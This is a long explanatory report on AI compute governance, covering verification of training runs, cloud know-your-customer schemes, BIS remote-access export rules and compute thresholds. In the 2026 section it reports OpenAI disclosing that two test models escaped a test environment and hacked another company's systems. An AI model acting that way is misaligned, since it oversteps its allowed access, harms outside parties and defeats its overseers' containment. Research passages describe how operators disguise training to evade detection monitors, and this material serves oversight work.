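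The lack of known failures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Good inspections may deter cheating, or the states that signed may not have wanted to cheat. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states where it had its strongest powers.

Baker lists several similarities between the two problems. Both concern equipment that has peaceful and dangerous uses, is owned by companies as well as governments, and is surrounded by secrecy. In both, counting the important items helps. AI's supply chain is far more concentrated than uranium's, which is an advantage. But enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and AI training leaves nothing obviously similar. Governments also took nuclear weapons seriously after seeing what they could do, whereas some of the risks from AI were still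 speculative.

The most important difference is that nuclear inspectors verify that an object is present and that nobody has opened a seal, while AI inspectors may have to verify what a computer did. Baker found no precedent for that. He was optimistic, provided researchers first develop secure, private and affordable ways to check hardware, but that condition includes most of what Shavit had left unsolved. The nuclear record supports the directory and the inspections quite well, but is almost no help with the transcript check.

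Baker's work is more useful for estimating the cost of inspections. He estimated that there were 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, compared with about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year. Even on the very unfavourable assumptions that AI chips produced the entire world economy and that examining one chip took 100 out of use for a day, he estimated that the interruptions would cost only about 0.006 per cent of world output, three times his estimate for nuclear inspections. These are rough estimates, and they leave out the cost of changing the chips and running the checks.

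Shavit's assumption that one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year can also be roughly checked against Baker's numbers. Baker estimated that the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year, or about 590 for each of its 280 inspectors, so 1,000 is ambitious but not absurd. Inspecting a chip for signs of tampering by a state would probably take longer than most of the IAEA's checks.

Baker advised starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and only began to look for undeclared ones after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. Baker also noted that changes needing approval from national legislatures took years longer, so an early agreement on AI should leave room to add verification methods without a new treaty.

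### Research since 2023

Work on transcripts began quickly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) presented checks that defeated all the published attacks on proof of learning, and tested them on two language models. The researchers said their methods were not provably robust and hoped others would try to break them. One check relies on models' tendency to fit recent training data unusually well for a while. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) pointed out that this effect might not always occur and that the method did not cover reinforcement learning. It addressed the noise problem instead, by controlling the small hardware variations that make repeated runs diverge.

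A cryptographic proof that a training run happened as described would remove the need to repeat any of it. But according to the 2024 paper, a recent system of this kind needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples, for an image model small by modern standards. Training a language model takes many thousands of much larger steps.

Much of the later research first addresses whether a group of chips took part in a large run at all, which is easier for a Verifier to determine than whether a run broke a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two ways to show that they did not. An operator can account for so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for a large run, or it can divide its chips into small pods whose outside connections are too slow for them to exchange the updates needed to train one model together. Shavit had mentioned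 limited connections as a possible condition for exempt chips.

Accounting for chip-hours works only if the Verifier can recognise training, and in 2026 several groups made progress on this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 1,400 records of the signals that chips give off about their own operation. Of the 93 training jobs in the data, 59 were disguised as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power that a single Nvidia H200 drew while it trained models, served users or did unrelated calculations. When the operator was not trying to hide anything, they could tell from five seconds of data which of the three the chip was doing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that the classifier had not seen. They also recorded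 another 680 traces of training altered to look like inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements to check an operator's own account of its work.

Baker has since moved from the nuclear comparison to the engineering. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in a facility's total electricity use, which rises and falls with each training step. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of the runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, one concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, hiding also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

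These results partly address the problem that forced Shavit to exempt some chips. They also help with older hardware, since a meter on the power supply needs no special features in the chip. But the evidence comes from single chips and simulations, and nobody has shown that the methods work in a real data centre whose operator is determined to cheat. A power meter also cannot show what data a developer used or what the model can do. It could be enough to enforce a ban on training at a particular site, but most of the rules on Shavit's list would still require a transcript.

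The Verifier also needs to know that an operator has declared all its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. The method does not establish whether the declared work complies with the rules. Small runs still largely cannot be verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and warns that checking anything much smaller would require more precise methods and more intrusion, perhaps into consumer hardware.

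Physical inspection is the most mature part of the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could inspect data centres now, although inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The review also cites a scheme for auditing AI companies. Its strictest level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks and monitoring designed to catch active deception, and the scheme's designers called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". So inspectors can already count a cooperative company's chips, but they could not yet rely on these methods against a hostile state.

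*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes practising verification on export controls, with methods such as video tours of data centres directed by a remote auditor. Governments could learn what works before they needed it for a treaty. Baker similarly advises beginning with a limited system. The Chip Security Act could provide such a start, but because it concerns where chips are, inspectors would gain little experience of checking what the chips compute.

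### The calls of 2026

For three years the demand for these tools came mostly from researchers. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something similar in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures at one count. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work deliberately. Shavit had made much the same point about competition in 2023, writing that responsible companies might avoid dangerous capabilities if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same.

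The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded favourably to the statement, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models.

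The July statement called for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and did not mention chips or inspections. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected comments showing how little the signatories had settled. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

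Shavit's design also fits this request less well than it first appears. He wanted to detect large training runs, but automated AI research would consist partly of inference, as AI systems write code and plan experiments, and partly of many small test runs. The detection methods of 2026 mostly treat inference as harmless and are designed to catch training disguised as inference. An agreement to slow automated research might have to limit some kinds of inference too, and a power meter that can distinguish inference from training cannot show what the inference is for.

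The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss such an agreement. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Verification would need an agreed rule, and a dialogue is an early step towards one. Shavit had imagined that China would accept checks in exchange for looser US export controls. That exchange has become harder to arrange in one respect, because BIS reopened some chip sales to China in January on other conditions, but the United States can still offer access to Nvidia's newest chips.

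## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Cloud companies bill customers by the chip and the hour, so they already have some of the information Shavit's inspectors would need. In 2023 several researchers proposed that governments require these companies to verify the identities of their largest AI customers. One reason was that the October 2022 export controls still allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy.

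CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), an article by Tim Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider, pointed to press reports that blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips by smuggling them and by renting them through the cloud. Three weeks later, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (2023), by the same three writers, added that anyone could rent A100s at competitive prices from the cloud business of Alibaba, a Chinese company. This is harder for the US government to address, because it can tell American cloud companies whom to serve and put pressure on foreign ones that need American chips, but it has little control over chips that a Chinese company already owns.

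BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The October 2023 revision stopped Chinese companies from taking delivery of chips through foreign subsidiaries but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, did not expressly cover Chinese customers' remote use of chips that stayed abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

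The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by renting servers in Indonesia, as the Wall Street Journal first reported. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly also trained language models in rented South-East Asian data centres.

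### Egan and Heim's scheme

The fullest proposal was *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim wanted to close the export gap and also to help the US government learn who was training the most powerful models, wherever the developer came from.

Egan and Heim's scheme starts with a threshold in total operations, which they suggested setting at about the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2 so that it would cover only a handful of models. A provider would estimate each customer's total from that customer's bills. An H100 at full speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, as outside estimates suggest, a customer would reach the threshold after about 5.6 million H100-hours.

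This count would be too high, because chips may deliver only a third of their rated speed and, as Egan and Heim note, trial runs can bring total use to two to four times that of the final run. A customer might therefore reach the threshold with a final run only a sixth to a twelfth of the size it was meant to catch. It is probably better to err in this direction, since the consequence is an identity check.

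Providers would start the checks before a customer crossed the line, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent. A customer who reached the threshold without passing them would lose access. The checks would cover:

- the company's registration, address, directors and board;
- the name, nationality, home address and official identity number of its key staff and of its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it;
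- the general purpose of the computing, and anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

The provider would compare this information with government registries, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and keep records of whom it had served or refused. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Suggested warning signs include an unclear source of funds, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

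A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could fine providers or order them to stop serving a customer, and it might also pay whistleblowers. It would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if training methods improved or raise it if society became better able to cope with AI.

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no provider would check them. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for these companies to monitor and record their own use under the same scheme, though this would probably need new authority from the president. Otherwise, Google could train a model of any size on its own chips without being checked, while a smaller rival renting from Google would be checked.

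### Why they opposed a ban

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have barred anyone in China from using controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim preferred to let most Chinese customers keep renting access. The only cloud restriction they proposed was a licence requirement for above-threshold compute sold to organisations on the Entity List. They also suggested that BIS could restrict cloud services that supported military, intelligence or security work, citing *Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud* (2023), a CSET study by Hanna Dohmen and colleagues.

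Egan and Heim's main argument is that renting out chips allows more control than selling them. Nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud customer gets a limited amount of computing for a limited time, and the provider can measure it and cut the customer off if circumstances change. They also expected a ban to push Chinese customers to other suppliers or to Chinese-made chips, so that American companies would lose business and the US government would know less.

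The argument that providers can shut off access is strong while a training run is under way. Once the run ends, the customer can copy the finished weights to its own machines, and the provider cannot take them back, just as a seller cannot take back a chip. Shutting off access is useful only if somebody recognises the problem during the weeks or months of training. Identity checks help because they happen at the start, but a company that passes them may still build something dangerous.

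### The banking comparison

Egan and Heim modelled their proposal on American banking law, which has required banks to identify customers and report suspicious activity for decades. By their account, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim concluded that regulators should be willing to issue serious fines from the beginning.

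Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers adapted too, by splitting larger sums between days or accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

Structuring is possible with compute even though the links between separate clouds are slow, because a developer can use the clouds one after another. It can train for a month with one provider, save the weights, and continue with another. If four providers each handled a quarter of a run at the threshold, each share would be below even the first warning level.

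To catch this, Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about customers, possibly using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they asked the government to publish guidance. They were somewhat encouraged by a 2014 statement from the competition authorities that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

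Both fields are also vulnerable to shell companies. Egan and Heim expected some help from a rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the United States to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury dropped that requirement for American companies. A cloud provider could still ask for the owners' names, but it would have less information to check them against.

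The comparison with financial institutions is least informative about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that these institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. But those figures cover a whole industry with a vast number of accounts. A scheme for customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a single project might involve a few dozen checks a year, and the providers' sales teams already negotiate with such customers in person. The burden would stay small only while the threshold stayed high relative to ordinary use. Because training compute is growing so fast, a fixed threshold would cover more and more customers.

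Banking also has international bodies that compute lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes common standards and lists countries that fail to apply them. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim wanted something like the Task Force for compute, but a government that adopted their scheme in 2023 would have had to start alone.

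### Objections and replies

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent even the provider from seeing the data. Egan and Heim argued that their scheme needs only information the provider already has for billing, such as the type of chip and the hours used. This is true of the threshold but less true of the high-risk profile, for which a provider might look at where a customer's data travels and whether its directors have ties to a country of concern. A careless provider could treat a founder's nationality as evidence against the company.

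Because cloud providers have limited access to customers' data, they also have limited knowledge of what customers are doing. Training a model and serving it to users both take a great deal of compute, and a provider cannot easily verify what a customer says it is using the compute for. Egan and Heim suggested looking at the kind of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are linked. They also urged research on network traffic and on proofs that customers could supply. Power measurements from 2026 would now help a provider tell whether a customer was training a model.

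Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues gave providers a larger role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). In their account, a provider can secure models and hardware, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by withdrawing access. Cloud companies already do something close to the first two, but verification and enforcement create a conflict of interest. Microsoft, Google and Amazon build AI models or have invested heavily in companies that do, and if they had to ask customers about large training runs, they would learn something about competitors' plans. Egan and Heim did not want providers to set the rules, and they warned the government to bring in outside experts to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator.

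Egan and Heim also conceded that if the United States acted alone, the customers who cared most about privacy could move to countries with lighter rules, and American cloud companies might lose their lead over time. They expected those companies' size to limit this in the near term, citing an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, most of them owned by American technology companies. For the longer term, they wanted agreements with Europe, Japan and other partners. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries and companies that refused to cooperate. This threat is credible while foreign data centres depend on Nvidia, and BIS based a rule on it three years later.

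### From cyberattacks to AI, 2021–2025

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the first American order to identify cloud customers. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts. The order was meant to combat foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise where their attacks came from, and had nothing to do with training AI. In its cybersecurity strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration committed to carrying out the order.

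By then, people working on AI had begun to ask for similar checks. Researchers in Britain called for them in March 2023. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the banking term when he proposed that companies running powerful AI models should know their cloud and their customers. Egan and Heim welcomed Microsoft's support, which they thought could help persuade governments that preferred light regulation, such as Britain's.

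One proposal combined rules against hacking and rules about frontier models in tiers, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those above the AI threshold. Rules against hacking have to cover very small customers because a hacker may need only one cheap server, but rules about frontier models can exempt nearly all customers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and took place in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second. The order also set separate reporting duties for AI developers.

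That speed equals about 100,000 H100s at the precision usual in training, five times the size of the cluster Amazon had announced. Since a model had to meet both conditions, a foreign customer could have stayed outside the definition by training for longer in a slower data centre. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would have half the required speed, but even running at a third of their rated speed, the chips would complete 10^26 operations in about ten weeks.

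The US Department of Commerce published its proposal in January 2024. American cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and certify their procedures every year. The department could also restrict or forbid service to particular foreign customers or countries. The identification requirement would apply regardless of how much compute a customer used. Since a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, it would in practice have to question all of them.

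Trade groups for cloud and internet companies objected to the cost and the collection of personal data, and warned that foreign customers would switch to other providers. Egan and Heim had tried to avoid these objections with a high threshold, and the objections were much stronger against a rule that covered every account. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

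### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS eventually addressed the problem by restricting chip exports. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 required a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

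The limit is a combined score of 12 million on the scale BIS uses for single chips. TechCrunch converted this to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about three times the limit even if each were only as fast as an H100.

The score measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count total operations. At a third of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in about two weeks, and in a year they could perform roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, about two-fifths of the estimate for GPT-4's training. A Chinese company could do this without bringing the data centre over the limit, but the data centre would need a licence if the company wanted 2,000 chips for a single afternoon.

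BIS adds up the computing that such companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share their work. As law firms describe it, a company could therefore stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It could not easily combine these chips for one large training run, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve a finished model.

The know-your-customer duty applies to cloud companies indirectly, through their chip suppliers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters must obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. A foreign cloud company that withholds this information therefore risks losing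 its supply of American chips, so customers can no longer easily avoid the checks by moving to a provider outside the United States.

An operator also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit with chips it already has, even if somebody else imported them. Operators that were already providing significant computing to such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS also imposed a general licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient's headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

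BIS exempted data centres that provide computing only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank existing content, such as products or videos, to choose what to show a user. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Applying it requires knowing what a customer uses the chips for, and Egan and Heim said providers often lack this knowledge. An operator could ask for a written promise, but the customer could switch the same cluster from training a recommender to training a language model within a day.

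Egan and Heim had hoped that better knowledge of customers would allow narrower restrictions. BIS instead bases its rule on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, and treats renting much like selling. Egan and Heim argued that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. If so, the rental rule could reasonably have been looser. The rule also does not serve their other purpose, because it gives the government no reports on large training runs by American developers or by foreign developers based outside the listed countries. It also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States, since it applies to chips that have gone abroad.

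Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. BIS now maintains that some past rentals were illegal because the earlier rules already required a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, Nvidia has taken a similar line, telling buyers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

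The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the doubt by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and impose penalties, as it does for exports. According to an official summary of an earlier version, carried in EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had no such authority. The House of Representatives passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that the bill could disrupt the compliance practices of cloud companies, which had assumed for nearly twenty years that renting out computing was not an export.

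By mid-November the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three chip measures cleared for the annual defence package, and the Act is not among them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, may serve part of the same purpose, since The Korea Times reported that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

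## Reporting and licensing thresholds set in training compute

Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to check any customer who used more than a set number of operations. Other proposals from 2023 would have required developers to report to a government, or get its permission, if they trained a model with more than a set number of operations.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023, contains an early version of a reporting threshold. OpenAI thought it important that major governments "have insight about training runs above a certain scale", but it did not name the scale or describe what developers should disclose. It also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need independent review before training, and might have to agree to limit how fast their compute grew. The statement committed OpenAI to very little because nobody had yet defined these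 terms.

### The proposals of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades, replied in TIME that six months was far too short.

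*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute that anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. Much of the disagreement over the plan depends on how likely people think disaster is. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the plan made sense for somebody who thought disaster 99 per cent likely, but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put the risk below 20 per cent.

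The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) followed in April with milder measures. Developers would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of AI compute. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify general-purpose systems, and others trained with a lot of compute, before deployment. A national agency would decide which systems were large enough to regulate. Governments would monitor data centres, and chip firmware would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute cited Shavit's design for the firmware, although that design would only have kept records for inspectors.

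Five days later, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser (2023) proposed that the government track advanced chips and require one licence for assembling a large cluster and another for developing a frontier model. Frontier models would also need strict security and independent testing, and large clusters would need a means of rapid shutdown, such as a power switch that nobody could access over a network. He stressed that the ideas were not his own and that none had received enough scrutiny.

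The proposals differed greatly in what they would have meant for a company about to train a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI's statement implied that the company would tell governments about the run. The institute's paper implied a risk assessment before the company got access to the chips. Muehlhauser's list implied a licence, and Yudkowsky would not have allowed the run at all.

None of the four expressed a threshold as a number of operations. Muehlhauser came closest, suggesting export controls on the models themselves that would cover any model trained with as much compute as $1 billion could then buy. Based on an estimate published three months later, that was around 10^27 operations, about 50 times the outside estimates for GPT-4.

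### "Frontier AI Regulation"

That estimate comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report, and enforcement, perhaps through licences to deploy such models or even to develop them. Any of these duties needed a legal test for which models count as "frontier".

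Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by the dangerous abilities they could have, but some of the proposed duties would begin before training, when there is no model to test. A regulator therefore needs a criterion based on how a developer plans to build the model. The paper offers one simple option, a rule that would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP".

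The paper argued that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that developers can apply it in advance because they plan their compute carefully. A threshold also tends to cover companies that can afford to comply, since 10^26 operations would then have cost nearly $100 million or more. The main drawback was that better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, so models below the threshold would gradually become more likely to be dangerous. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

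A developer could also release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments might set minimal rules for publishing the weights of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

They also considered defining the frontier by comparison, with regulators exempting any model likely to perform worse than the best model already shown to be safe. This definition would adjust as new models appeared. But a newer model might be more capable despite using less compute, because of better data or a new algorithm. To judge whether a model was exempt, regulators would need details of its data and algorithms that companies keep secret.

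The paper made no firm recommendation. It used 10^26 again as a possible floor below which all models would be exempt, to spare small companies and academics. This second use is easier to defend than the first, which implies that models above the line could well be dangerous. The exemption requires only that models below the line are very unlikely to be dangerous, which was a reasonable judgement in 2023.

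### The executive order and the EU's lower number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to both American developers and foreign cloud customers. The order gave no reason for the number. The paper may have influenced the choice, but a round number somewhat above the compute used to train the largest existing models was also an obvious option.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and dangerous uses. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share safety test results, but the order did not require anyone to get permission to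 train a model. Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

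At full speed, 10^26 operations take about 1.16 million H100-days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, a company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so reaching it in the same period would take about 29 chips, a number that a university department could rent.

A cluster at the reporting limit could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 per cent. A developer with 29,000 H100s would have had to report its model but not its cluster, because those chips reach only about 3 × 10^19 operations a second at the usual training precision. The order also did not specify the precision at which to count operations, a problem that BIS's scoring of chips had avoided. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the cluster limit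 could mean 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. GPT-4 was probably above this threshold and below the American one. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The European threshold is less decisive than the American one was, because a developer may argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can designate a smaller model. The Commission can also change the threshold.

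### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a regulator cannot test every model and needs an easy way to choose which ones to test. They do not usually claim that large models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, regard the threshold as an initial filter that identifies models for closer examination. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts a model only if the tests find some.

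A compute threshold works as a filter because the most capable general-purpose models have usually been those trained with the most compute. If a language model ever helps an amateur make a biological weapon, it will probably be one of the largest models that does so first. A regulator could set the threshold between the current generation of models and the next, test the new models, and raise the threshold if they prove harmless. Transformer adds that most of the alternatives are worse, because the number of users is unknown until after release and testing the abilities of every new model would be ruinous for start-ups.

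This argument works well for false alarms. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has paid for some tests, which add little to the cost of a $100 million training run. The argument is weaker on misses, because a small dangerous model never reaches the second stage.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, was a listed co-author of "Frontier AI Regulation". A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she made the best-known case against that paper's simplest option, a training-compute threshold. She concluded that the thresholds in force were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

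Hooker argued first that compute is a poor guide to performance. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She attributed such results to better data and better methods, many of which add little or no training compute.

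But these comparisons count weights, and a small model can take a great deal of compute to train if its developer uses more text. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token (a word or part of one) in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B, so Falcon took about five times as much compute, although it has more than 22 times as many weights. Falcon is still a counterexample, but both models used less than 10^25 operations, so neither the American nor the European threshold would have covered them. The example shows that compute ranks mid-sized models badly, which matters less to a regulator than whether it identifies the leading ones.

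Hooker's second argument was that, to justify a particular threshold, a government should be able to explain which dangers appear at that scale. Scaling laws help little here, because they do not reliably predict specific skills and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Neither the United States nor the EU had explained its choice of threshold, and in July 2024 no deployed model exceeded 10^26 operations. Hooker worried that governments with few technical staff were preparing for hypothetical models while existing ones were already doing harm.

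Anderljung and colleagues had accepted most of these facts about prediction, but they saw the possibility of unexpected abilities as a reason to examine each new generation of large models before release, while Hooker thought it left the choice of threshold without scientific support. Both can be right, since a government may have good reason to test the largest models without having one to prefer 10^26 to, say, 3 × 10^25. The exact number matters less for a duty to report than it would for a ban.

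The biological threshold is Hooker's strongest example. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also easily avoid the rule by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which raised the limit from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. Galactica, a science model from Meta, had some ability with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

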